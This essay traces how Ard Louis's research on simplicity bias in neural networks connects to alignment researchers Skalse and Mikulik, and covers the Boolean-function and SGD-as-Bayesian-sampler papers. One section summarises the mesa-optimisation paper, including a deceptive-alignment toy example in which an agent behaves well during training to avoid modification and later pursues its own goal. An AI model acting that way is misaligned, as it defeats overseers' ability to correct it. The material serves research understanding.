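# Ard Louis's influence on alignment researchers, including Joar Skalse and Vladimir Mikulik

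## Louis's group and its account of why large networks generalise, to 2018

Ard Louis is a professor of theoretical physics at the University of Oxford whose interests include self-assembling DNA, theories of evolution and machine learning. Since 2018 his group has argued that large neural networks, the systems behind modern AI, predict well on new data because a simple function typically takes up far more of the space of possible network settings than a complex one. In 2019 the group co-wrote a paper with Joar Skalse and Vladimir Mikulik, who research AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. That same year, Skalse and Mikulik also co-wrote the paper that introduced the inner alignment problem.

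A neural network turns an input into an output using many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps, usually by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), until the outputs match a set of examples. The network generalises if it then gives right answers on examples it was not trained on. Physicists have long distrusted models with many adjustable numbers, or parameters. In the University of Oxford's *Deep neural networks and Occam's razor*, a commentary on the group's later work, Louis retells Freeman Dyson's story of showing Enrico Fermi a calculation that closely matched Fermi's data but had four free parameters. Fermi answered with John von Neumann's joke that four parameters are enough to fit an elephant and a fifth will make its trunk wiggle. Modern networks can have millions or billions more parameters than data points. The worry is an old one in machine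 learning too. The supplement to *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023), by Mingard, Rees and colleagues, quotes the statistician Leo Breiman asking in 1995 why heavily parameterised networks do not overfit, meaning match the training examples but fail on all others.

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) made the puzzle much sharper. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained standard image-recognition networks on data in which random labels replaced the true ones, so that a picture of a frog might carry the label "truck". The networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly, but did no better than chance on new images. When trained the same way on the true labels, the same networks predicted the labels of new images well. They still generalised well, if slightly less so, when Zhang and colleagues switched off the usual techniques for discouraging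 overfitting.

Classical learning theory guarantees good generalisation only for methods that choose from a sufficiently limited class of functions. In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out that training does not restrict large networks to such a class, because the networks can fit random labels. They still treat why large networks generalise as an open problem.

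A huge number of functions fit the training examples equally well, so something must steer training towards those that generalise. Whatever makes a learning method prefer some of these functions over others is called its inductive bias. Many researchers suspected that the bias came from stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the training algorithm, but Louis's group looked at the network before any training.

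### From weights to functions

The group's central object is the parameter-function map, which maps each setting of a network's weights to the input-output function the network then computes. Many settings can give the same function. For example, a toy network might have one input x, which is 0 or 1, one weight w and one offset c, and output 1 if wx + c is greater than 0 and 0 otherwise. If w and c can each be −1, 0 or 1, the nine possible settings give only four functions.

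| Function | Settings that give it | P(f) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always 0 | 5 | 5/9 |
| Always 1 | 2 | 2/9 |
| Copy the input | 1 | 1/9 |
| Reverse the input | 1 | 1/9 |

The last column gives the prior over functions, P(f), which is the probability that a network with randomly drawn weights computes the function f. Even here the prior is far from uniform, and the two constant functions together account for seven ninths of the probability.

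Suppose there is one training example, in which input 0 gives output 0. "Always 0" and "copy the input" both fit it, but they disagree about input 1. Someone who draws weights at random and keeps only the draws that fit the example (Bayesian sampling, in this context) will get "always 0" five times out of six. The example does not favour either function, so the preference comes entirely from the prior. No training algorithm is involved. The group separately tested whether SGD behaves like this kind of sampling in 2020 and 2021.

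### An idea from biology and physics

Louis's group studied other kinds of input–output maps before it turned to neural networks. *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs* (Dingle, Camargo and Louis, 2018) examines maps from across the sciences, including the map from an RNA sequence to the shape into which the molecule folds. There are about 10^33 sequences of 55 letters and 10^13 possible shapes, but fewer than 0.1% of the shapes account for half of the sequences. Random mutations would therefore produce those shapes again and again during evolution. In an Oxford lecture, *Why the world is simple*, Louis applies the same mathematics first to evolution and then to neural networks.

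That mathematics comes from algorithmic information theory. The Kolmogorov complexity K of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, while the results of a million coin flips almost certainly have high complexity because no program much shorter than the string can print them. In the 1970s Leonid Levin proved that a universal computer fed random programs produces an output x with probability 2^−K(x), up to a constant factor, so simple outputs are exponentially more likely than complex ones. Neither an RNA molecule nor the map from a network's weights to its function is a universal computer, so Dingle and colleagues needed a weaker version of Levin's result.

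Their argument uses codes to bound the complexity of a map's outputs. A short program can run the map on every possible input and count how often each output appears. The program stays short however many outputs there are, because it needs only the map and the number of inputs. A standard coding method then gives each output a codeword of about 1 − log₂P bits, where P is the output's probability, so common outputs get short codewords. An output produced by one input in eight gets about 4 bits, and one produced by one input in a million gets about 21. The program and the codeword together identify the output, so its complexity, given the map, cannot exceed the length of the codeword plus a constant. For a network, this means that a function with no short description can fill only a small part of parameter space.

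A complicated map could already contain the details of a complex output, which would then have a short description given the map. Dingle and colleagues therefore require the map to be much simpler than its typical outputs. They require it to be nonlinear and to have many outputs and far more inputs than outputs. It also must not produce mostly pseudorandom outputs such as the digits of π, which look complex to any practical test although a short program generates them.

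One obstacle remains, which is that nobody can compute K exactly. The group substitutes an approximation, K̃, usually based on Lempel-Ziv compression, which counts the distinct patterns in a string. In the notation of Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, the resulting bound for a network is

P(f) ≲ 2^−(bK̃(f) + a)

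The constant b sets how quickly the upper bound on probability falls as complexity rises, and a shifts the whole bound up or down. Both depend on the network and the complexity measure, but not on the function f. (The 2018 papers swap the two letters.) The sign ≲ means that the bound is approximate. Dingle and colleagues call this step an ansatz, an assumption to check against data. They estimate the slope b in advance by dividing the logarithm of the number of outputs by the largest complexity among those outputs.

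The bound is only an upper limit on probability, so a simple function can still be rare, and many are. Randomly drawn inputs nevertheless tend to produce outputs whose probability is close to the bound, because those outputs account for most of the probability.

Dingle and colleagues checked the prediction on RNA folding, a model of the body's daily clock with 15 parameters, a model of financial trading and a set of rules for drawing plants. In each case probability fell with complexity roughly as predicted. *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity* (2025) reports that the same pattern has since been found in other systems, including protein structures and finite-state machines. The most instructive case in the 2018 paper is a map that multiplies a string of bits by a fixed matrix of random +1s and −1s and then applies a threshold. Some outputs were far more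 likely than others, but the likely ones were not simpler, because the matrix was too complicated for the argument to apply. When Dingle and colleagues replaced it with a matrix built from one simple repeating row, simplicity bias (the tendency for simple outputs to have much higher probability) appeared.

### The test on neural networks

That failure need not apply to neural networks, even though they also multiply by matrices and apply thresholds, because their random weights are the input to the parameter-function map, not part of the map itself. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) argue in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* that the map is simple, since it consists of reading a list of weights, filling in the network and running it on every input. The map's description grows only slowly with the number of inputs, while a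 typical function on n bits takes 2^n bits to write down.

Valle Pérez and colleagues tested the prediction on a network small enough to sample, with seven inputs, each 0 or 1, two hidden layers of 40 neurons, and a single output of 0 or 1. Seven bits give 128 possible inputs, so a string of 128 bits records the network's output for every input, and there are 2^128 (about 3.4 × 10^38) possible functions. They first checked that the network was capable of complicated behaviour by training it to reproduce each of 1,000 randomly chosen functions, and it succeeded every time.

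They then drew random weights many times and recorded which function each draw produced. The main plot in the first version of the paper used 10^8 draws, and the final version of 2019 used up to 10^10. Some functions came up repeatedly, although a sample of 10^8 would almost certainly contain no repeats if all functions were equally likely. The frequent functions all had low Lempel-Ziv complexity. The pattern also held under other measures of complexity, such as the length of the shortest logical formula for the function, and under other ways of drawing the weights.

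In the first version, the fitted ceiling had a slope of about 0.38 and an offset near zero. A function that always gives the same answer has a complexity of 7 on this scale, so its ceiling is about 16%. At a complexity of 70, the ceiling is about one in a hundred million.

In the final version, Valle Pérez and colleagues estimate that the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude. They reached this figure by fitting Zipf's law, under which the tenth most common function is a tenth as likely as the most common one, and extrapolating it to all 2^128 functions. Nobody has observed most of that range, because even 10^10 draws cannot reveal a probability much below one in 10^10.

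### From simple functions to good predictions

A bias towards simple functions helps only if the function to be learned is itself fairly simple. Valle Pérez and colleagues tested this by training the small network on 64 of the 128 inputs and measuring its errors on the other 64. For comparison they used an "unbiased learner", which picks at random, with equal chances, from all the functions that fit the 64 examples. Both had perfect scores in training. When the target was simple, the network found much simpler functions than the unbiased learner and made far fewer errors on the unseen inputs. Its advantage shrank as the target became more complex, and on truly random targets it did no better than the unbiased learner, and sometimes worse. (Plain SGD often failed to fit the complex targets, so most of these runs used a variant that returns more often to the examples the network gets wrong.)

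They tied the two halves of the argument together with a theorem by David McAllester from the branch of learning theory known as PAC-Bayes. Suppose a learner draws its function from the prior, restricted to the functions that fit m training examples, and let P(U) be the total prior probability of all the functions that fit. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected error is at most

(ln(1/P(U)) + ln(1/δ) + 2 ln m + 1) / m

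The first term matters most. With 64 examples, δ = 0.05 and equal probability for all 2^128 functions, P(U) is 2^−64 and the bound is about 0.89, which is worse than guessing. If P(U) were one in ten thousand, the bound would be about 0.34. A strongly biased prior can make P(U) that large when the target is simple, because it gives so much probability to the simple functions that fit the examples.

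In the final version, the group extended the calculation to standard image datasets. Direct sampling is infeasible there, so they approximated the prior with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that describes very wide random networks. The bounds were fairly tight, and they rose as the group randomised more of the labels, just as the real errors did. They also depended on the assumed spread of the weights. When Valle Pérez and colleagues used the spread they measured after SGD training, the bounds rose above 50%. They took this as a possible sign that SGD adds a helpful bias of its own.

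The theorem holds for any prior, including one that favours complicated functions, and gives a low bound whenever the prior suits the target, so it does not show that simplicity itself is good for prediction. Sterkenburg and colleagues raise a similar objection to simplicity explanations in general, saying that they know of no theorem that connects the simplicity of an individual model to good generalisation. To fill this gap, the explanation has to assume that the patterns people train networks on are mostly simple. Valle Pérez and colleagues make this assumption openly, and warn that a bias towards simplicity may do harm on highly complex problems. The assumption is plausible for images or physics, but the experiment on 128-bit strings cannot establish it.

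### What the bound leaves open

Mingard, Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the bound has been rigorously proved only for true Kolmogorov complexity, and only when that complexity is large. The version that uses Lempel-Ziv compression works remarkably well on small systems, but they say the theory does not yet fully explain why. The bound also depends only weakly on the details of the network, so it may miss differences between architectures that would matter to an engineer choosing between them.

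More seriously, the bound does not explain why a network is biased at all. If every function had the same tiny probability, the bound would still hold, but there would be no simplicity bias. Slides by Louis (2025), *Inductive bias and feature-learning, two challenges understanding DNNs*, reproduce a passage from the group's later work that makes this point and gives a real example. In deep networks with certain activation functions, such as tanh, the bias fades once the random weights are spread widely enough. Engineers do not normally use such settings, but the example shows that a network's bias needs its own explanation. In 2019, Mingard, Skalse and colleagues supplied a small part of that explanation with a proof for the perceptron, a single-layer network.

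## 2019: Skalse and Mikulik co-author papers on network bias and on inner alignment

Skalse and Mikulik co-wrote two papers in 2019. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which has five authors, came out in June and introduced the inner alignment problem. The perceptron paper followed in September, with Chris Mingard as first author and Louis as last. It cites no work on AI alignment, but the June paper cites Louis's group once, in a passage about what kinds of program training is likely to find.

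### A proof for the simplest network

A perceptron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold. Mingard and colleagues fixed the threshold at zero and gave the perceptron n inputs, each 0 or 1, which makes 2^n possible input patterns. They then asked how many of those patterns a perceptron with random weights would classify as 1. Calling that number t, they proved that every value from 0 to 2^n − 1 is equally likely:

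P(t) = 2^−n

The value 2^n cannot occur, because the all-zeros pattern always gives a total of zero and so an output of 0. The theorem's only assumption about the weights is that flipping the sign of any of them leaves the probability of the draw unchanged. A bell curve centred on zero meets this condition, and so do many other distributions.

The proof treats the random draw as two steps, first the sizes of the weights and then their signs. All 2^n combinations of signs are equally likely. Mingard and colleagues show that, once the sizes are fixed, each combination of signs gives a different t. There are also 2^n possible values of t, so each comes from exactly one combination and has probability 2^−n.

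Two different combinations of signs can never give the same t. An input pattern switches some weights on and leaves the others off. The weights that are on sum to more than zero exactly when the positive weights that are on and the negative weights that are off have a larger combined magnitude than all the negative weights. As the input runs through all its patterns, the group made up of "on" positive weights and "off" negative weights runs through every subset of the weights once. So t is the number of subsets with a larger total magnitude than the negative set. Different negative sets have different total magnitudes (exact ties have probability zero), so they have different places in the ranking of subsets by magnitude and different values of t.

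Suppose a perceptron has two inputs, with weights of sizes 2 and 1. If both weights are positive, it outputs 1 for three of the four input patterns. With weights of 2 and −1 it outputs 1 for two patterns, with −2 and 1 for one, and with two negative weights for none. Each case has probability 1/4. At t = 1 and t = 2, the function depends on which weight is larger in size. If the two weights are drawn independently from the same distribution, either is equally likely to be larger, so the two possible functions at each of these values of t are equally likely.

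| t | P(t) | Functions with that t | P(f) for each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1/4 | Always 0 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1/4 | "First but not second"; "second but not first" | 1/8 |
| 2 | 1/4 | Copy the first input; copy the second input | 1/8 |
| 3 | 1/4 | "At least one input is 1" | 1/4 |

This crowding becomes much more severe with more inputs. With seven inputs, "always 0" is the only function with t = 0, so it has probability 1/128. Seven functions share the 1/128 at t = 1, so they average 1/896 each. Mingard and colleagues expect far more functions to share the 1/128 at each t in the middle of the range. If all 2^128 functions of seven bits were equally likely, "always 0" would have a probability of about 3 × 10^−39.

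Mingard and colleagues describe this as a bias towards low entropy. If p is the fraction of patterns that a function maps to 1, its entropy is −p log₂p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 0 for a constant function and 1 for an even split. The bias holds only on average. In the table, "at least one input is 1" is twice as likely as "first but not second", although both have an entropy of about 0.81.

Unlike the group's earlier upper bound on P(f), the theorem proves that a bias exists. But low entropy is only a rough stand-in for simplicity, because a function that copies one of its inputs is very simple but has the highest possible entropy. Mingard and colleagues therefore also looked for a bias among functions with the same t. When they sampled a seven-input perceptron, the seven most common functions with t = 64 were those that copy a single input. They did not prove this second bias, and it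 was weaker when they drew the weights from a uniform distribution instead of a bell curve.

Practical networks have more than one layer, usually with a simple operation between them such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and keeps positive numbers unchanged. Mingard and colleagues proved that, for infinitely wide networks without threshold terms, adding a ReLU layer never raises the average entropy, and lowers it unless all the inputs are perfectly correlated. (With threshold terms, the result requires either a large enough spread in those terms or enough layers.) In their experiments, the two constant functions took up almost all of the probability as the number of layers grew.

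They found one exception to the bias. If the inputs are made of −1s and 1s instead of 0s and 1s, a perceptron without a threshold always maps half of them to 1 and half to 0, because any input it maps to 1 has an opposite that it maps to 0. The bias came back as they added layers.

A strong bias towards constant functions, which give the same answer for every input, does not obviously help prediction. A network meant to tell cats from dogs should not start with a preference for calling everything a cat. Mingard and colleagues make a similar point about batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales the signals inside a network. Other researchers had argued that it makes constant functions less likely. Mingard and colleagues suggest that, if so, this might help explain why the technique improves generalisation on datasets with evenly balanced classes. The theorem is best read as an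 exact account of one bias in a very simple network, and it does not show how much of the success of large networks comes from that bias.

### Optimisers inside trained models

The June paper is about what a trained network might be doing internally. Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser because it does not search for anything, though its designer was one. A training algorithm such as SGD is also an optimiser, since it searches for weights that do well on the training objective.

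Most trained networks are more like the bottle cap, but a network could also learn to run its own search, for example by predicting the results of several plans and choosing the best. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimiser, with "mesa" as a counterpart to "meta". They illustrate the idea with evolution, which selected organisms for passing on their genes but produced human brains that pursue other things, such as food and company. People who decide not to have children may be pursuing those things successfully, even though they aren't passing on their genes.

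A mesa-optimiser's objective is whatever objective happened to produce good results in training, not one that someone wrote down. The inner alignment problem is how to make that objective match the one used for training. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish it from outer alignment, which means making the training objective match what the programmers want.

Their simplest example is an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red, and gets a reward for reaching a door. An agent that aims for doors and an agent that aims for red things will both earn the full reward. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the first agent will go to a door and the second will go to a red object. The second agent still navigates as well as before, but towards the wrong thing.

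As in the group's work on generalisation, the training data alone do not determine which solution training finds. But in the maze, the possible solutions give the agent different goals, so finding the wrong one could do more harm than an ordinary mistake.

Hubinger and colleagues worried most about deceptive alignment, in which a mesa-optimiser behaves well during training because doing so serves a different objective. In their toy example, an agent gets five attempts at a small grid. The training objective is to reach corner A, but the agent's own objective is to reach corner B as many times as possible. Training can change the agent after each of the first two attempts, but not later. If the agent goes straight to B, training will replace its objective, and it will reach B only once. If it goes to A twice and then switches to B, it will reach B three times.

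The example assumes that the agent knows all of this. More generally, Hubinger and colleagues say that deceptive alignment requires three things:

- The mesa-optimiser's objective must extend beyond the next change to its weights.
- It must have some model of the objective that training is selecting for.
- It must expect the threat of modification to end at some point.

They acknowledged in 2019 that this was speculative, writing that existing systems did not produce dangerous mesa-optimisers and that nobody knew whether future systems would.

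### What the citation supports

Hubinger and colleagues draw on work by Louis's group when they ask why training would produce a mesa-optimiser. One of their answers is compression. Suppose a network has to find its way through one long, complicated maze. A list of every turn would be a long description of the solution, while a general method for searching mazes could be quite short. If training favours short descriptions, it might therefore produce a network that can solve any maze, even though it has only seen one.

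For this to work, training has to favour short descriptions. Hubinger and colleagues say that almost any training method would have some bias towards simplicity, and they name three possible sources. A network of limited size has less room for long descriptions. Programmers may add explicit penalties or design constraints. The architecture may also have an implicit bias, for which they cite the 2018 paper by Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis. They conclude that a stronger bias towards simple solutions makes training more likely to find a compressed policy, such as a mesa-optimiser.

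So the citation supports one of three sources of simplicity bias, in one of several arguments for expecting mesa-optimisers. Another of those arguments does not need simplicity at all. It starts from the fact that training has to spread its effort over every situation a system may face, while a system that searches can concentrate on the situation in front of it. Hubinger and colleagues express this with a toy model, in which training settles on the amount of search x that makes the following as large as possible:

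(P − f(x))/N + x

Here P is the total effort available in training, N is the number of distinct situations, and f(x) is the effort needed to build a system that can do x units of search. For example, if each unit of search takes ten units of training effort, search is worth building when there are more than ten situations. This calculation doesn't depend on the prior over functions.

Simplicity also matters in parts of the paper that don't cite the group. Hubinger and colleagues argue that many wrong objectives will be simpler than the right one, which makes them easier for training to find. They also suggest that a deceptive model may have a shorter description than one with the right objective built in, because it can infer the training objective from its surroundings. Both arguments would be weaker if neural networks had no bias towards simplicity. The group's experiments are therefore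 relevant to more of the paper than the single citation covers, but it is hard to say that the paper depends on them, because Hubinger and colleagues treated simplicity bias as something nearly everyone would grant.

The group also measured something different from what the compression argument requires. Valle Pérez and colleagues measured the complexity of a function, meaning the full list of a network's answers. Hubinger and colleagues state explicitly that whether a system is an optimiser depends on its internal structure, not its answers. A network that searches and a network that has memorised the results of the same search compute the same function, so P(f) counts them together. We therefore cannot infer from a high prior probability for that function which of the two networks training will produce.

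Whether a simplicity bias favours mesa-optimisers also depends on the kind of simplicity. Hubinger and colleagues think that a preference for short descriptions favours them, while a preference for fast computation works against them. They conjecture that the smallest logic circuit that solves a problem can never be a mesa-optimiser. The complexity measures used by Louis's group include the length of the shortest logical formula for a function, which is closer to the size of a circuit than to the length of a program. On that measure, a simplicity bias might not favour mesa-optimisers.

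The function-space view fits the red-door example better. The two agents behave differently once the doors are blue, so they compute different functions, and a prior over functions could in principle favour one over the other. Hubinger and colleagues did not try to calculate whether it would. The group's experiments used strings of 128 bits, a very different setting from agents in mazes.

### The evidence on mentoring

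The documents don't establish that Louis taught Skalse and Mikulik or shaped their thinking, though the two shared authors and the citation make that a natural guess. On the Boolean paper, Mingard, Skalse and Mikulik all gave Hertford College, Oxford, as their affiliation, while Louis and Valle Pérez gave the Department of Physics. This places the first three at the same college, but it doesn't show who supervised them or how they joined the project.

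Only Mingard's case is clear. In the acknowledgements of the doctoral thesis *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (2025), Mingard thanks Louis for the chance to do a machine learning project as a second-year undergraduate, and for supervising further research from then until the doctorate. Mingard also thanks "Guillermo", evidently Valle Pérez, for an introduction to machine learning, and "Vlad and Joar" for help in moving from physics towards computer science. If these are Mikulik and Skalse, as seems very likely, the only personal influence on record involving them is the help they gave Louis's student.

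Mingard's thesis does not show who did what on the 2019 Boolean paper, because Mingard describes individual contributions only for the papers that form part of the thesis. According to a University of Oxford page for prospective students, each of the group's master's students in physics has a doctoral student or postdoctoral researcher as a day-to-day mentor. If Skalse and Mikulik had a similar arrangement, they may have worked mostly with someone other than Louis. But the page does not include any names or cover students from other departments.

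Skalse's doctoral supervisor was Alessandro Abate, a professor at Oxford. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse (2025) thanks Abate for mentorship and names Mikulik and van Merwijk among many people whose conversation helped the research. Louis is not on the list, but that is weak evidence of anything, because the thanks cover only the doctorate, which came after the Boolean paper. Hubinger and colleagues do not thank Louis by name for comments on drafts either, although they also thank everyone else who gave feedback. These documents establish that Louis, Skalse and Mikulik wrote a paper together, but none shows that Louis supervised or mentored either of the other two.

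### What Skalse and Mikulik did next

Skalse stayed in contact with the group's work for longer. A second paper with Mingard, Valle Pérez and Louis appeared in 2021. Skalse's profile page on the forum LessWrong lists both that paper and *Risks from Learned Optimization* among five highlights from a career in AI safety. The other three are about reward learning and guaranteed safety, which became Skalse's main subjects.

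Reward learning is the attempt to infer what people want, usually as a reward function that scores outcomes, instead of writing it down by hand. Skalse concentrated on inferring it from behaviour. The difficulty is similar to that of the red doors, since several reward functions can explain the same actions. In the thesis, Skalse proves that a good inductive bias mostly can't make a learning algorithm pick the right one if the method has to work for every possible true reward. If two rewards lead to exactly the same behaviour, the algorithm receives the same data and gives the same answer for both. That answer can be right for both only if the two rewards are equivalent for the purpose at hand. If they are some distance apart, the answer must be at least half that distance from one of them.

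Louis's group avoids this conclusion by assuming that real targets are mostly simple. Skalse considers what happens if both the true reward and the algorithm's possible answers belong to a restricted set. Some of the negative results can then fail, although Skalse finds that most of the analysis carries over. An assumption about simplicity would fit naturally here, but Skalse does not bring in the prior over functions or cite anything by Louis's group in the thesis. Skalse did write about the group's results in forum posts in 2020 and 2023.

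Joar Skalse left the doctoral programme on 5 May 2025, according to the University of Oxford's student record, *Joar Skalse*. Skalse co-founded a start-up called Deducto, ran it in 2025 and 2026, and now works at King's College London as a postdoctoral researcher in technical AI safety, according to the college's staff profile, also titled *Joar Skalse*. The profile lists learning theory, reward learning and logic among Skalse's interests.

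Mikulik moved further from the group's approach. The online bibliography *Vladimir Mikulik* runs from the two 2019 papers to 2023 and lists no later papers from Louis's group. Several entries concern language models built by the AI company DeepMind, including a 2021 report on Gopher and a 2023 study of Chinchilla. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020) concerns how an agent learns while it is running rather than which function training selects, so it is further from the group's interests than its title may suggest. It is closer to mesa-optimisation, since Hubinger and colleagues had pointed to research of this kind as the closest that existing work came to producing mesa-optimisers.

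By 2023 Mikulik was working mainly on interpretability, the study of how a network computes its answers. *Tracr*, for example, is a tool that turns a human-written program into the weights of a network, so that researchers can test their methods on a network whose workings they already know. Interpretability is almost the reverse of the function-space view, in which researchers set aside the individual weights and study only the function they produce. But it addresses the question that *Risks from Learned Optimization* had left open, how to tell whether a network is searching, because answering it requires looking inside the network.

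## 2020 and 2021: the claim that training resembles random sampling, and how alignment researchers received it

Louis's group had found a bias in random networks, but in practice researchers train networks with SGD rather than by drawing random weights until a draw fits the data. The group's finding would therefore explain little about trained networks if SGD had strong biases of its own. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez, Skalse and Louis, 2021), which first appeared in June 2020, measured how far SGD differs from this kind of random sampling.

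### Two ways of arriving at a function

Given a training set S, P_B(f|S) is the probability of getting the function f by Bayesian sampling, that is, from random weights that happen to fit S. For any function that fits S, Bayes' rule gives

P_B(f|S) = P(f) / P(S)

where P(S) is the total prior probability of all the functions that fit. Dividing by P(S) leaves the relative odds of these functions as they were in the prior.

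P_SGD(f|S) is the probability that SGD, starting from random weights, has arrived at f when it first gets every example in S right.

Suppose that only three functions fit the data, with prior probabilities of 1/8, 1/64 and 1/512. These add up to 73/512, so random sampling returns the functions with the following probabilities:

| Function | P(f) | Probability under random sampling |
| --- | --- | --- |
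| A | 1/8 | 64/73, or about 0.88 |
| B | 1/64 | 8/73, or about 0.11 |
| C | 1/512 | 1/73, or about 0.01 |

If 1,000 SGD runs ended at A about 850 times, at B 130 times and at C 20 times, SGD would be close to a random sampler. If they ended at each function about equally often, training would have removed the bias in the prior. If most of them ended at C, SGD would have a strong bias of its own.

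P_B and P_SGD can differ because P_B depends on how much of parameter space computes f, while P_SGD depends on how many starting points lead to f. In principle, many training runs could end at a function that takes up little of parameter space.

### What Mingard and colleagues measured

Two training runs will almost never produce networks that classify every possible image the same way, so Mingard and colleagues counted two networks as computing the same function if they gave the same answers on a fixed set of held-out examples, usually 100 images. They used only tasks with two possible answers, so for 100 images there are 2^100 (about 10^30) possible functions that fit the training data.

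One task was to tell odd from even handwritten digits, using 10,000 training images from MNIST, a standard collection. The others used film reviews, radar measurements of the upper atmosphere and pictures of clothing. The networks included fully connected networks, convolutional networks, which are designed for images, and an LSTM, which reads text in sequence. Mingard and colleagues also tried several popular variants of SGD, such as Adam and Adagrad.

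To estimate P_SGD, they trained between 10,000 and a million networks per experiment, each from a new random start, and counted how often each function came up. They couldn't estimate P_B this way, because random weights almost never classify 10,000 images correctly. Instead they used a Gaussian process, as the group had for its earlier bounds on image data. The Gaussian process is exact only for infinitely wide networks, so they compared real training runs with an approximation to random sampling.

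On the MNIST task, with a million samples from each method, the functions found by SGD misclassified 1.88% of the held-out images on average, against 1.61% for the Gaussian process. The two methods had 913 functions in common, which held 97.70% of the probability under SGD and 99.96% under the Gaussian process. The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability under both methods. The two estimates of a function's probability usually agreed to within a factor of ten. That is a loose fit by ordinary standards, but a factor of ten is small compared with how widely the probabilities vary. They average about 10^−30 across all 10^30 functions and a per cent or more across these few tens.

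Random sampling also strongly favoured functions that generalise well. Only about one in 10^25 of the possible functions makes three or fewer errors on the 100 images, so the prior has to favour such functions enormously for them to come up at all, let alone dominate. SGD practically never finds functions with many errors, so Mingard and colleagues could not measure how often it does and could only conjecture that its preferences follow the same pattern over the whole range.

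Changes to the network also tended to shift both probabilities in the same direction. When they added max-pooling (a step that keeps only the strongest signal in each small patch of an image) to a convolutional network, the function with the fewest errors became more likely under both Adam and random sampling. Average error under Adam fell from 2.25% to 1.96%.

The match was less close in other experiments. With cross-entropy, the most common measure of error in training, the estimates were further from equal, possibly because calculating P_B then required a second approximation. The probabilities also changed with batch size, the number of examples used for each update to the weights, although changing the size of the updates could compensate. On the radar data, Adam had an error rate of 4.59%, against 5.41% for the Gaussian process. On MNIST, the match became closer as the training set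 grew from 1,000 to 20,000 images.

The agreement over hundreds of functions is less impressive than it looks. Mingard and colleagues found that a network's errors on different images were roughly independent. If it gets one image wrong 30% of the time and another 10% of the time, it gets both wrong about 3% of the time. Two methods that agree on which images are hard will therefore agree on the probabilities of all the common functions, and any two good classifiers might agree to some extent on which images are hard.

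But another of their experiments suggests that the agreement is not automatic. The neural tangent kernel is a mathematical model of gradient descent in an infinitely wide network that learns in infinitely small steps. Its average error on MNIST was 1.69%, between those of SGD and the Gaussian process, yet the functions it found accounted for only 65.8% of SGD's probability. By this measure, random sampling modelled SGD better than this idealised version of gradient descent did.

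### Skalse brings the work to alignment researchers

In December 2020 Skalse posted *Why Neural Networks Generalise, and Why They Are (Kind of) Bayesian*, a short introduction to the group's papers, on the Alignment Forum. The post pointed readers to a longer summary by Mingard, *Neural networks are fundamentally (almost) Bayesian*. Skalse mentioned "some involvement" in the research but gave the main credit to Mingard and Valle-Pérez.

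Skalse argued that neural networks, or something like them, may well be part of future AI systems with general intelligence, so researchers need to predict how networks will behave in new situations, which depends on their inductive bias. Skalse thought that understanding this bias would help to explain why networks work at all, why tiny changes to an input can cause errors, and how likely training is to produce mesa-optimisers, the trained models with objectives of their own that Skalse had helped to describe in 2019. This is the clearest link Skalse drew between the two lines of work, but the post does not try to work out whether the prior favours mesa-optimisers.

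Evan Hubinger, the first author of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, replied that the results looked like strong evidence that SGD was the wrong place to look for the source of networks' inductive biases, and that researchers should pay more attention to architecture. Hubinger had always thought it obvious that architecture contributes a great deal, but was surprised that SGD seemed to add so little. This was hard to reconcile with earlier arguments and experiments on how gradient descent differs from random search. Hubinger also wondered whether the result would hold at larger scale, since more gradient descent might bring out more of its quirks. Asked again later, Hubinger called random search a pretty good first approximation and remained unsure how much the remaining differences matter.

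Hubinger cared about the source of the bias because it affects whether training favours mesa-optimisers, and whether it favours ones that only appear to share the training objective. If the bias comes from the prior, researchers could in principle study it without training anything.

### How good is the fit?

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, at first doubted that the graphs supported the conclusion. Many showed large departures from equality, and he saw no statistical measure of fit. The graphs were enough to show that the architecture contributes to the bias, but SGD could still be making a large contribution that the scatter obscured. Wentworth was also puzzled that a claim about training should involve test data. Skalse explained that the test images serve only to sort functions into a manageable number of groups, and that the correct labels aren't used for this.

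After hearing from Mingard and making a rough calculation from the graphs, Wentworth accepted that the vast majority of the inductive bias comes from the prior, though the data could not rule out a small contribution from SGD. In a later review of Skalse's post, Wentworth called the research the most important work on understanding neural networks when it came out, and said it had changed how they thought about optimisation in general. In a system with far more parameters than data, the best settings form long ridges rather than isolated peaks. Wentworth proposed treating training as a random draw from the starting distribution, restricted to those ridges.

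Wentworth's model goes further than the experiments because it describes where the weights end up, whereas Mingard and colleagues compared only the functions that the weights compute. SGD could favour some parts of a ridge over others and still find each function about as often as random sampling would.

The Alignment Newsletter, a digest of alignment research edited by Rohin Shah, also covered the paper. Its summary accepted the main point but called the discussion of Bayesian inference and Kolmogorov complexity a distraction, and raised concern about applying the Gaussian process approximation to real networks. Skalse replied that other researchers had used Gaussian processes successfully with much larger image networks.

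The newsletter also described a possible difference between the two methods. SGD might stop at the edge of the region where the network fits all the training examples, while random sampling draws from the whole region. This may matter little in practice, because nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional shape is close to its surface. In a 1,000-dimensional ball, the outermost 1% of the radius contains more than 99.99% of the volume. Skalse added that the group had also trained well past the edge, with little effect on the probabilities.

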